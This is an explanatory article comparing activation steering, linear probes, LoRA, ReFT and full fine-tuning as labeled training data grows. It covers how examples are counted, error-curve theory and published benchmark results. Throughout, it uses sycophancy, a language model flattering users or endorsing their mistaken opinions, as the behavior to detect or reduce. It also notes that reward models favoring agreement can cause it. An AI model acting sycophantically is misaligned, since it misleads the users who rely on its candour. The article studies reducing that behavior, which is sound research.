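# Activation Steering and Fine-Tuning as Labeled Data Grows

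## The methods, and how their data are counted

Activation steering and fine-tuning are two ways to change how a trained language model behaves. Fine-tuning continues the model's training, which changes its weights, the numbers that stay the same across conversations. Steering edits the intermediate values the model computes as it processes and generates text, without changing the weights. Both usually rely on labeled examples of the behavior. To detect a behavior rather than change it, people can similarly train a small classifier on a model's intermediate values or fine-tune a whole model to act as the classifier.

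A team that wants its chatbot to flatter users less might have anywhere from 10 to 10,000 examples of flattery. A common rule of thumb is to use steering when data are scarce and fine-tuning when they are plentiful. The reasoning is that steering has few adjustable numbers, so it needs little data to set them and soon stops benefiting from more. Testing this rule takes care because researchers mean different things by "100 examples".

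### What each method changes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, often a few thousand numbers long. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using information from earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model converts it into a prediction of the next token. The activation, h, is the vector for one token at one layer. Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that the correspondence need not be exact, only stable enough for an edit along the direction to have a predictable effect.

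Researchers call flattery of the relevant sort sycophancy: the model agrees with a user's stated opinion whether or not the opinion is correct. In its simplest form, steering against sycophancy replaces each activation at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, sets how much of it to add.

The most common way to get d is the difference in means: the average activation on examples that show the behavior, minus the average on examples that do not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed it from multiple-choice questions. They appended the letter of the sycophantic answer to a question, ran the model and recorded the activation at that letter, then did the same with the letter of the other answer. Averaging the difference over n questions gives

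d = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Computing the vector takes two runs of the model per question and no gradient descent. The vector points toward sycophancy, so a negative α reduces sycophancy. When a user proposed eating nothing but dessert, Llama 2 7B called the diet a great idea with the vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted.

Such a vector can also capture any other difference between the two halves of a pair, including the answer letter, A or B. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this by ending both halves with the same "Answer: (A)", so only the content before it differs.

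A good value of α does not carry over from one model to another. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) settled on −2,000 for the sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and −200 in Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller at the steered layer. Researchers have to find the value by trial for each model, which also uses data.

A linear probe reads the activation and leaves it as it is. It multiplies h by a learned vector w and squashes the result into a probability:

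p = σ(w·h), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w until p is high on examples labeled sycophantic and low on the rest. The probe's w can also be used as a steering vector, and the difference-in-means vector can be used as a detector by taking its dot product with h. A fine-tuned detector performs the same task as the probe and uses the same yes/no labels, but training it also changes the model itself.

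Full fine-tuning for control works from demonstrations, each a prompt with a full written response. For sycophancy, the prompt might contain a user's mistaken opinion and the response a candid correction. Training adjusts every weight so as to maximize the sum, over all tokens of all responses, of

log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the response)

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, keeps this objective but restricts what can move. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

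W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096, where the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, moves the low-rank change from the weights to the activations. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Mh + b − Rh)

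Here R has r perpendicular rows of length one, which span a small subspace. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates in that subspace, and Mh + b gives the learned coordinates that replace them. The rest of h stays the same. A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and uses h′ = h + Uᵀ(Vh + b), which is in effect LoRA applied to activations. Setting V to zero and r to 1 reduces DiReFT to plain steering, which adds a fixed vector times a number to h. ReFT therefore lies between steering and LoRA, and unlike plain steering, its edit can depend on the activation.

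Several methods fall between fixed vectors and ReFT. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of control and detection methods, tests a supervised steering vector of the form h + w, where gradient descent fits w to demonstrations. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) takes d from a probe, then learns a second vector c to compute the coefficient from the activation, α = c·[h, 1]. Algebraically, this is rank-1 DiReFT with the output direction fixed in advance by labeled prompts. "Steering" can thus mean anything from subtracting two averages to a small training run, and the data needed vary with the method.

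The methods differ widely in how many numbers they set. The counts in the table are for activations 4,096 numbers wide and, in the weight-based methods, a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

| Method | Numbers to set | Usual data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | a written instruction |
| Difference in means | 4,096, by averaging, plus the coefficient | contrastive pairs or labels |
| Linear probe | 4,096 | yes/no labels |
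| Learned steering vector | 4,096 | demonstrations |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | demonstrations |
| ReFT, rank 1 | 8,193 | demonstrations |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | demonstrations |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | demonstrations or rewards |

The LoRA figures follow from the rule that a rank-r correction has r × (inputs + outputs) parameters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical width. A real model has many such matrices, so the absolute gap in parameter counts grows with the number of matrices that full fine-tuning updates. Hu and colleagues cut a saved GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by training rank-4 corrections to two of the attention matrices in each layer.

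### What counts as one example

A yes/no label is the kind of supervision that takes the least work to produce. For sycophancy, someone reads an exchange and marks whether the reply flatters the user. Sometimes no one has to read the examples at all. For most of their tasks, Hsu and colleagues put the same source prompts into two templates, one that mentions the wanted behavior and one that does not, and labeled each result by its template.

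A contrastive pair consists of two texts that match except for the behavior, such as a sycophantic and an honest answer to the same question. Papers count pairs inconsistently. *AXBENCH* reports 144 training examples per concept, half of which express the concept (positive) and half of which do not (negative). *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of steering methods, reports 72 contrastive pairs per concept, which is also 144 responses. The fine-tuning baselines in *AXBENCH* discard the negative examples and train on the other 72. The negative examples take little work to produce, since they are the model's own ordinary answers and all concepts share them.

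Demonstrations take the most work to prepare. Writing a candid, useful reply to a user's mistaken argument may take a person several minutes, compared with a few seconds for a label. Hsu and colleagues note that a labeled prompt in their data needs only "a single label rather than a multi-token completion". The size of the difference depends on who writes the demonstrations. In 5 of Hsu and colleagues' 11 tasks, another language model, o3-mini, wrote them, and Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 machine-written examples at about $0.008 per concept. Demonstrations are nearly as cheap as labels when a stronger model already shows the wanted behavior, but if only a doctor or a security engineer can write a good response, 100 demonstrations may cost more than 10,000 labels.

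The same data can also serve as both pairs and demonstrations. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the multiple-choice data they had used to build their steering vectors, training it to predict the answer letter. Each item was therefore a demonstration one letter long. This makes the comparison of data fair, but a one-letter answer gives fine-tuning far less to learn from than a written paragraph would.

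A reward scores a response the model itself has produced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model toward responses that score well. Direct preference optimization trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. To reduce sycophancy, a grader might mark down replies that endorse a false claim. The model can answer each prompt many times, so the number of scored responses may be ten or more times the number of prompts. Rewards can also cause sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues note that a reward model that gives agreement higher scores can override a correct answer the language model has encoded.

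### Examples spent on tuning

Every method has settings that its formula doesn't specify. Steering needs a layer and a coefficient, LoRA needs a rank and a learning rate, and ReFT needs a set of layers and token positions to intervene on. Labeled examples used to choose these settings are part of the data the method uses, whether or not a paper includes them in its headline count.

Labels used to tune a steering vector's strength are easy to overlook. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar and colleagues compared a sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 labeled question pairs with ready-made vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge", which other researchers had extracted without any sycophancy labels. But the role vectors still needed a coefficient to set their strength. Each tuning run chose it from eight nonzero values using half of a benchmark's 300 questions, all of which are labeled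 with the answer that matches the user's opinion. A role vector therefore uses no sycophancy labels for its direction but at least 150 labeled questions for its strength.

In studies with very small training sets, the gap can be reversed, with steering using more labeled data than fine-tuning. The main experiments of Hsu and colleagues use 10 demonstrations per task. LoRA and ReFT train on these 10 and use another 10 to decide when to stop. Contextual steering uses the same 20 demonstrations plus, in a typical task, 200 labeled prompts to find the direction and 100 more to choose the probe's settings. Steering with a fixed coefficient doesn't use the written responses, but it tries 20 coefficients on each prompt and scores every output with another model or by exact match, so 10 prompts require 200 scored outputs. All of this is legitimate, and the labels were easy to produce, but "steering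 with 10 examples" understates what a replication would require.

*AXBENCH* similarly uses data that the size of its training set leaves out. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on 5 instructions and had a language model judge the 70 outputs, nearly as many as the 72 positive examples in the training set. They then measured performance on 5 other instructions. Prompting and fine-tuning didn't need this step because they had no steering strength to choose. Wu and colleagues chose the learning rates, batch sizes and number of passes through the data in a separate search on 10 concepts. Spread over 500 concepts, that search adds almost nothing per concept, but a team that cares about one behavior would have to run all of it for that behavior alone.

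Some studies tune their settings on the same questions they use to report results. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and picked the best by its effect on their 50 held-out test questions, which biases the reported effects somewhat upward. *ReFT*, by contrast, kept tuning and test sets apart, and chose its settings for the commonsense and arithmetic tasks using examples set aside from the training data.

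Prompting, the alternative to steering and fine-tuning, needs no training examples. A developer can write "tell the user when they are wrong" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In *AXBENCH*, another language model writes the instruction from a short description of the concept. One sentence is enough to start, but prompting can also use data, for instance when the prompt includes a few sample exchanges or when someone tries several wordings on labeled cases and keeps the best. Ostermann and colleagues stress how sensitive results are to wording. A comparison of steering with fine-tuning that leaves out prompting can show which of the two works better, but not whether either was worth collecting the data for.

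### The crossover point

The crossover point is the data budget above which one method outperforms another on a stated measure. To find it, researchers train both methods at several budgets, plot each method's average score against the budget, and see where the lines cross. The lines may cross more than once, or not at all within the range tested. If scores vary widely between runs at the same budget, it may only be possible to estimate a range for the crossover point.

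A comparison of the methods must first specify what the horizontal axis measures. When Hsu and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations from 10 to 100 and then 450, contextual steering kept using the directions it had already extracted from labeled prompts. All the methods start at 10 if the axis counts demonstrations, but LoRA starts at 20 and contextual steering at about 320 if it counts every labeled item, including those for validation. The scores are the same in both plots, but the second plot shifts the steering curve to the right, which moves any point where it crosses another curve. The axis could also measure money or hours of work, which is often more useful for a practical decision.

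The measure matters just as much. Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both have a language model grade each output from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how well it addresses the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F), and combine the grades as

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with a score of zero if any grade is zero. Suppose a strongly steered model produces on-topic gibberish full of the target concept, with grades of 2, 2 and 0. Judged on the concept alone it gets full marks, and judged on the overall score it gets nothing. A steering method might lead fine-tuning at every budget on one measure and at none on the other.

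Tuning procedures also affect the curves. Hsu and colleagues trained LoRA, ReFT and contextual steering with the same learning rate on every task, which saves data but disadvantages any method that would have done better with a different rate. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately. Yang and colleagues chose one coefficient per steering method on the full evaluation set and kept it fixed when they reduced the training data. They acknowledge that this may inflate the results somewhat. Their low-data scores also depend on a coefficient that someone with only a handful of examples could not have chosen so well.

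Yang and colleagues define sample efficiency as the share of a method's own full-data improvement that it recovers from fewer examples. This is a sensible way to describe one method, but it cannot locate a crossover between two. A method that gains 0.2 points with all the data and 0.18 with a tenth of it is 90 percent efficient, yet it does worse with both amounts of data than a method that gains 0.6 and 0.3. Finding a crossover requires the methods' actual scores on the same task. The task must be defined as narrowly as the measure, because picking between two printed answers and writing a free reply to a user are different tasks, even when both are called sycophancy.

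## Theory: why more examples could change the ranking

The case for switching from steering to fine-tuning as labeled data grows rests on the standard statistical trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error a method would still make with unlimited examples, because it can't represent the right answer exactly. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one particular finite sample. Methods with few parameters tend to have more bias, and flexible methods more variance. Collecting more examples reduces only the variance.

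### Two error curves

The simplest model gives each method a floor, which stands for its bias, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, n. Suppose that

steering error = 0.20 + 0.5/n

fine-tuning error = 0.05 + 8/n

The four constants are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| Examples (n) | Steering error | Fine-tuning error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 50 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
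| 100 | 0.205 | 0.130 |
| 1,000 | 0.2005 | 0.058 |

The curves cross where the gap between the floors, 0.15, equals the gap between the shrinking terms, 7.5/n, which is at n = 7.5/0.15 = 50. Steering is close to its floor after 10 examples, so the next 990 barely improve it, while fine-tuning keeps improving.

The crossover point depends heavily on the floors. If steering's floor were 0.06 instead of 0.20, the curves would cross at 750 examples. If it were 0.05 or lower, they would never cross, and steering would always stay ahead. The curves also never cross if fine-tuning has the lower floor and a shrinking term no larger than steering's, because fine-tuning then leads from the first example. The rule of thumb therefore holds only if steering has the higher floor and fine-tuning has the larger shrinking term.

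The formula is only a rough guide at very small n. With three examples, it gives fine-tuning an error of 2.7, which is impossible if the error is a failure rate.

Earlier work on classifiers found the same pattern. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends a 2001 result by Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan on naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes estimates each feature's average separately within each class. When all features vary equally, it separates two classes along the difference between their means. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, fits all its weights together and has the lower final error. Under the paper's assumptions, though, doubling the number of features roughly doubles the examples it needs to approach that error, whereas naive Bayes needs only a constant number more to approach its own.

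One of those assumptions is that a fixed share of the features differs between the classes, which may not hold for a subtle behavior. Zheng and colleagues also tested pretrained vision models on two image datasets. Naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster in every setting, but they reported a change in which classifier was more accurate for models pretrained on labeled images, and contrasted these with self-supervised models. Language models learn mainly by self-supervision, so this result may not apply to them. Their experiments also compare two classifiers on top of a frozen model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself.

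### How fast a difference in means settles

For the simplest kind of steering, it is possible to derive the shrinking term. Let μ be the true difference in means, and let d be the estimate from n positive and n negative examples. Each sample average misses the true average by a random vector with expected squared length T/n, where T is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Subtracting one average from the other combines two such errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error spread over many of them is nearly perpendicular to μ, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

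|d|² ≈ |μ|² + 2T/n

The cosine of the angle between d and μ is then about |μ|/|d|, or

cos(d, μ) ≈ 1/√(1 + r/n), with r = 2T/|μ|²

Here r is the noise-to-signal ratio. For r = 25, the cosine is 0.53 with 10 examples of each kind, 0.89 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000, so the estimated vector d is off by about 58, 27 and 9 degrees. The fraction of d's squared length that is perpendicular to the true direction is r/(n + r). When n is much larger than r, this is close to r/n, the form the two-curve model assumes.

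The derivation doesn't require activations to follow a bell curve or vary equally in all directions. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a fixed set of concept examples and N random comparison examples. In that setting, the variance of the difference in means is the total variance of the comparison activations divided by N, whatever their covariance.

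A ratio of 25 is pessimistic for at least one contrast. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) ran 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts through Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose activations have 1,536 coordinates. Depending on the layer, the distance between the two averages was 33 to 61 times the standard deviation of a typical coordinate. That implies an r between about 0.8 and 2.8, for which the formula predicts a cosine of 0.88 to 0.96 from 10 prompts of each kind. Varshney also tested a closely related formula for the agreement between vectors from two separate halves of the data, and its predictions were within 0.001 of the measured values at all six layers tested.

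Harmful and harmless prompts are an easy case. They came from two different datasets, so some of the distance between them may reflect style and format. A sycophantic and an honest answer to the same question probably differ less, which raises r. But pairing the answers lowers r, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the question contributes to both. The number of examples a steering vector needs therefore depends on the behavior and on how well the examples match. Researchers can measure that number by recomputing the vector from fresh samples.

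If the two answers in each pair differ in an unwanted way, such as the sycophantic one always being longer, adding more pairs of the same kind cannot remove that difference. The steering vector converges just as quickly, but to a direction that mixes sycophancy with length, and this adds to the steering error that remains however many pairs are used.

### What a fixed vector cannot express

The rest of the floor comes from the form of the edit. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and may add a constant vector. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as changes to those two parts:

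Δh = (ΔW)x + Δb

Fine-tuning can change both W and the constant b. Standard LoRA changes only W, by a low-rank amount, and steering changes only b. A weight change therefore shifts the activation by an amount that depends on the input, whereas a steering vector produces the same shift for every input. Rank-1 LoRA lies in between. Its B is a single column and its A a single row, so its shift is

(ΔW)x = B(A·x)

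The direction, B, never changes, but the number A·x sets a different strength for each input, and can even reverse the sign.

For example, suppose users are wrong half the time, and the ideal edit moves the activation by −1 along the sycophancy direction when the user is wrong and leaves it unchanged when the user is right. The best single shift is −0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every input no matter how many examples are used to choose it. Rank-1 LoRA can do better if some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates separates mistaken users from correct ones. If the ideal shift were −1 for everyone, a fixed vector could match it exactly. Steering's error floor should therefore be high for behaviors that require different edits for different inputs, and low for those that require a uniform change, such as a more formal tone.

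The example overstates the limitation somewhat, because later layers are nonlinear and the same shift at one layer can affect the final text differently depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning also doesn't always use its extra freedom. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined LoRA adapters trained on tasks where a model generalizes far beyond its training examples. It compared the vectors an adapter added at 40 token positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated description of the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine was close to 1 or −1 for nearly every pair, so the adapters had learned to add a vector along a single direction, though sometimes conditionally. On tasks like these, fine-tuning may have little or no advantage in its floor.

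The choice of which weights to train also matters. In transformer attention, the value and output matrices determine what information moves from earlier tokens to the current one, while the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it comes from. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified form called linear attention, that a rank-one change to a value or output matrix shifts all activations along one fixed direction, whatever the data. A rank-one change to a query or key matrix produces shifts whose direction varies with the context. In the paper's experiments, query and key changes also had to be larger to affect behavior comparably. When training could alter all the attention matrices, the two kinds of change interacted, so their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects. LoRA on value and output matrices is thus closer to steering than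 LoRA on queries and keys, even at the same rank.

### Weight updates as activation shifts

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when steering can reproduce what fine-tuning does. They studied the transformer's MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. It computes intermediate values m from its input and multiplies them by an output matrix, giving y = W_out·m. For small changes, one can ignore the products of two changes and write

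fine-tuning: Δy ≈ (ΔW_out)m + W_out·Δm

steering before the MLP: Δy ≈ W_out·Δm′

In the first line, Δm comes from changes to the MLP's inner weights, and in the second, Δm′ comes from steering its input. The second terms can match if some shift of the input has the same effect as the new inner weights on every token. But steering before the MLP has no counterpart to the first term, the change in the output matrix. Steering after the MLP avoids this problem because a sufficiently flexible edit there could reproduce any change in the MLP's output.

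ReFT, which edits activations within a small learned subspace, makes the connection concrete. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier and plainer account, substitute y = W_out·m into ReFT's formula and obtain a shift of

Rᵀ(M − R)W_out·m + Rᵀb

The first term is what a low-rank change to W_out would produce, and the second is a constant steering vector. ReFT can therefore reproduce a change to W_out only if that change lies within ReFT's subspace.

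Editing the MLP's output misses part of the layer, because a skip connection carries the MLP's input around the MLP and adds it to the output. Changes to attention can therefore bypass the MLP. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent as large as the full output of its block, so they steered after the skip connection, where an edit can act on everything the block passes on. Even there, a linear edit cannot always reproduce the effect of a linear edit to the MLP's output. Their theorem gives the remaining error in terms of how differently the same inputs are arranged relative to one another at the two places.

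The link between weight updates and steering holds only for small edits, because the neglected terms grow with the square of the edit's size. Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest how small the edits must be. For weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors, the log-odds of the target behavior rose almost linearly at small multipliers, then flattened.

Another argument for equivalence doesn't require small changes, but it has little practical use. It defines an ideal edit as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's. Adding this edit to the original activation reproduces fine-tuning perfectly, but computing it requires the fine-tuned model. This establishes that a suitable edit exists, but not that a simple formula can express it or that it could be found from 50 examples. In their earlier account, Adila and Cooper found that these ideal edits lay close to a low-dimensional subspace,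 yet replacing them with their best linear approximation did about as badly as ReFT or worse.

Simple edits do much better when trained end to end. Adila and colleagues compared rank-8 steering at every block with full fine-tuning on six question-answering, mathematics and list-processing tasks. They reported that the average accuracy of rank-8 steering was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning across the models tested. A variant with only a fixed learned vector at each block trailed full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, depending on the model. With Qwen 3 4B, the fixed-vector variant matched full fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics but fell 11.8 points behind on ListOps, which asks for the value of nested list expressions. Since the training sets ranged from about 1,100 to 97,000 examples, these gaps reflect the methods' error floors more than small samples.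 Fixed vectors trained by gradient descent and applied throughout the model seem to have quite low floors on most of these tasks, except where the right computation depends heavily on the input.

Steering and fine-tuning can also work together. For a block that computes x + F(x), where F is the MLP, Adila and colleagues prove that changing the MLP's output weights and applying linear steering to the block's output can together represent functions that neither can alone. In one dimension, for example, let F(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so that the block's output has a slope of 1 for negative inputs and 2 for positive ones. Retraining the output weight changes only the slope for positive inputs, while linear steering multiplies both slopes by the same number. Using both methods, one can set the two slopes independently.

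When trained together, steering and fine-tuning tend to learn the same thing early in training. Adila and colleagues prevented this by forcing the two sets of updates into perpendicular subspaces. Across nine combinations of model and task, this constrained joint method beat the best single method three times, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied twice and lost four times. Its greater expressive power did not reliably improve results, even with thousands of examples.

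With few examples, a more flexible method can do worse than a simpler one. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* compared fixed vectors with shifts that depend linearly on the activation, in a small artificial network that assigns several labels to each input. The input-dependent method did better when the task required a more complicated transformation or when the activation space was cramped. On easy tasks, it needed more data than the fixed vector. The two-curve model predicts this when both methods have about the same floor, because the flexible method has more numbers to estimate and gains nothing from them. The study included no language models, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show where a crossover would fall for a chatbot.

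### Detection on unfamiliar inputs

For detection, the two-curve model must also account for the possibility that test inputs may differ from training inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argues that fine-tuning can beat a linear probe on inputs that resemble the training data but do worse than the probe on inputs that don't.

A linear model shows why. Let a pretrained matrix F turn an input x into features Fx, and let the detector's score be w·(Fx). Probing trains only w. Fine-tuning also changes F, and each gradient step on an example x changes it by a multiple of wxᵀ. If a new input z is perpendicular to every training input, xᵀz is zero, so fine-tuning leaves the features Fz unchanged. But it has adapted w to the changed features of the training inputs, so w no longer fits Fz. The probe avoids this mismatch because its w was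 trained on features from the same F that it applies to z. The paper proves that fine-tuning does worse than probing in such directions when the pretrained features are good.

If a sycophancy detector is fine-tuned on political conversations and then applied to code reviews, another thousand political conversations might improve it on politics without fixing its mismatch on code. A thousand varied conversations would cover more of the possible directions, so the mismatch would affect fewer of them. The number of examples a fine-tuned detector needs to overtake the probe can therefore depend on how varied they are, and a detector that overtakes the probe on familiar inputs may never do so on unfamiliar ones.

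The distortion is worst when w starts out random, since large early errors cause large changes to F. The paper proposes training a probe first, starting w from the probe's weights, and then fine-tuning the whole model. This gave better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A team can therefore combine the two methods, though it still needs enough data to make the second stage worthwhile.

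### Why parameter counts predict little

Pretrained models often adapt with far fewer effective degrees of freedom than they have trainable parameters, so the variance of full fine-tuning need not grow in proportion to the parameter count. If it did, full fine-tuning with 100 examples would be hopeless. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta trained only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across all the weights of the language model RoBERTa. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this reached 90 percent of the score from training every weight. Larger models tended to need fewer such numbers after the same amount of pretraining. The paper also derives bounds on generalization error that depend on this smaller count rather than the total number of weights.

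This weakens the argument that fine-tuning must do badly on small datasets. In the two-curve model, the 8 in 8/n might be 2, which would move the crossing from 50 examples to 10. The argument still holds to some extent, because the experiment shows that a good solution exists within 200 random directions, and finding it still takes data. The 90 percent is also a share of the full score, and a model could get part of that score by guessing.

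A method with few parameters doesn't necessarily have a high floor either. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each controlling a fixed pattern of weight changes. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the model's average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. A steering vector for a model of that size has thousands of adjustable numbers, so if it has a high floor, that is because it adds the same shift to every input, not because it has too few numbers.

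The kind of supervision also mattered. On grade-school mathematics problems, the 13-parameter model scored 91 percent when trained with reinforcement learning and 83 percent when trained on written solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on written solutions makes the model absorb wording and other irrelevant details, whereas a reward for a correct answer isolates what matters. The size of the gain over the untrained model is uncertain, because the paper lists that model's score as 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in a table, but this doesn't affect the gap between the two training methods.

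The reinforcement learning run that trained only 13 parameters still used about 90,000 scored responses, from three passes over about 7,500 of those problems with four attempts at each problem per pass.

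## Comparisons at a single small budget

In most direct comparisons of steering and fine-tuning, researchers train both methods on one dataset of modest size and report one score for each. Such a study therefore measures only one point on each method's error curve. Published results differ on which method performs better, and the difference seems to depend more on how researchers trained each method than on how much data they used.

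### The 2023 sycophancy dispute

When Panickssery and colleagues released their steering method in 2023, they reported that a sycophancy vector outperformed supervised fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. Both methods used the same two-choice questions, and fine-tuning trained the model to predict the answer letter. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model toward sycophancy and another away from it, training only the layer where the steering method added its vector. They then asked new open-ended questions, such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and used Claude 2 to judge how many answers were sycophantic.

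| Percent of answers judged sycophantic | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned toward sycophancy | 6 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Steering increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning did, raising the rate from 8 to 22 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for fine-tuning. Combining the two raised it to 32.5 percent. Developers would normally want to reduce sycophancy, and steering lowered the rate to 1 percent while fine-tuning lowered it to 2 percent. Critics pointed out that ordinary fine-tuning had nearly eliminated sycophancy, and that subtracting the vector afterward had no further effect. One of them had asked from the start how anyone could know that the vector did more than fine-tuning could, since Meta had probably never trained Llama 2 against obvious sycophancy.

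The team acknowledged that the test could not show an added benefit from combining the methods to reduce sycophancy, because each method alone had already brought it close to zero. They said they would need harder questions. They still claimed that the effects of the two methods add up, but the table supports this only for increasing sycophancy.

The training format also limits what the result means. The fine-tuned models picked the trained letter more than 95 percent of the time on held-out two-choice questions, and lagged only in generalizing to written answers. The team's explanation was that a one-letter target soon provides little training signal. The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the target letter, so at p = 0.99 the loss is only 0.01 and there is almost nothing left to learn. The difference in means can still pick up whatever else distinguishes the model's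 activations when it gives one answer from those when it gives the other. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test fine-tuning on candid written replies, which a developer who wants such replies could do.

The prompting baseline, which put a few sample answers in the prompt, was even weaker. On the 13B model, non-sycophantic samples appeared to increase sycophancy. The team acknowledged that they had not optimized these prompts and that every experiment used a system prompt asking the model to be honest. Critics suggested simply telling the model not to be sycophantic.

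Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, reported a larger advantage for steering, also on multiple-choice questions. Their method runs a model on a training set and builds the steering vector from the model's mistakes, for example by contrasting the correct answer to each missed question with the answer the model chose. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, steering raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 22 points on average, while fine-tuning raised it by 9. Steering the fine-tuned model gave no detectable difference from steering alone. However, Cui and Chen searched for the best layer and strength for steering but took the fine-tuned model from another group's work, so they did not hold the data or the tuning effort equal. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the same kind of steering gave little or no benefit for two of their three models.

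### AXBENCH

*AXBENCH* compares the methods on many more behaviors and scores written responses directly. Its concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to break activations into thousands of candidate features. Wu and colleagues took written descriptions of 500 such features for each of four settings, two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini wrote the 72 positive examples for each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. At test time, the model had to include the concept in its answers to new instructions unrelated to it.

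The overall score, described earlier, is the harmonic mean of the three 0-to-2 ratings. A response with a clear concept (2), a partly relevant answer (1) and fluent text (2) scores

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

which is lower than the ordinary average of 1.67, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the weakest rating.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
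|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not run | not run |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

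LoReFT, the main version of ReFT described earlier, roughly ties with prompting on the 2B model but falls far behind it on the 9B model, even though prompting uses none of the 144 examples. Many of these concepts are easy to name in an instruction, which helps prompting. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic descriptions lean toward features of particular words and miss more abstract ones. The result may therefore not carry over to a behavior like sycophancy, where a model may fail to identify flattery in its own responses.

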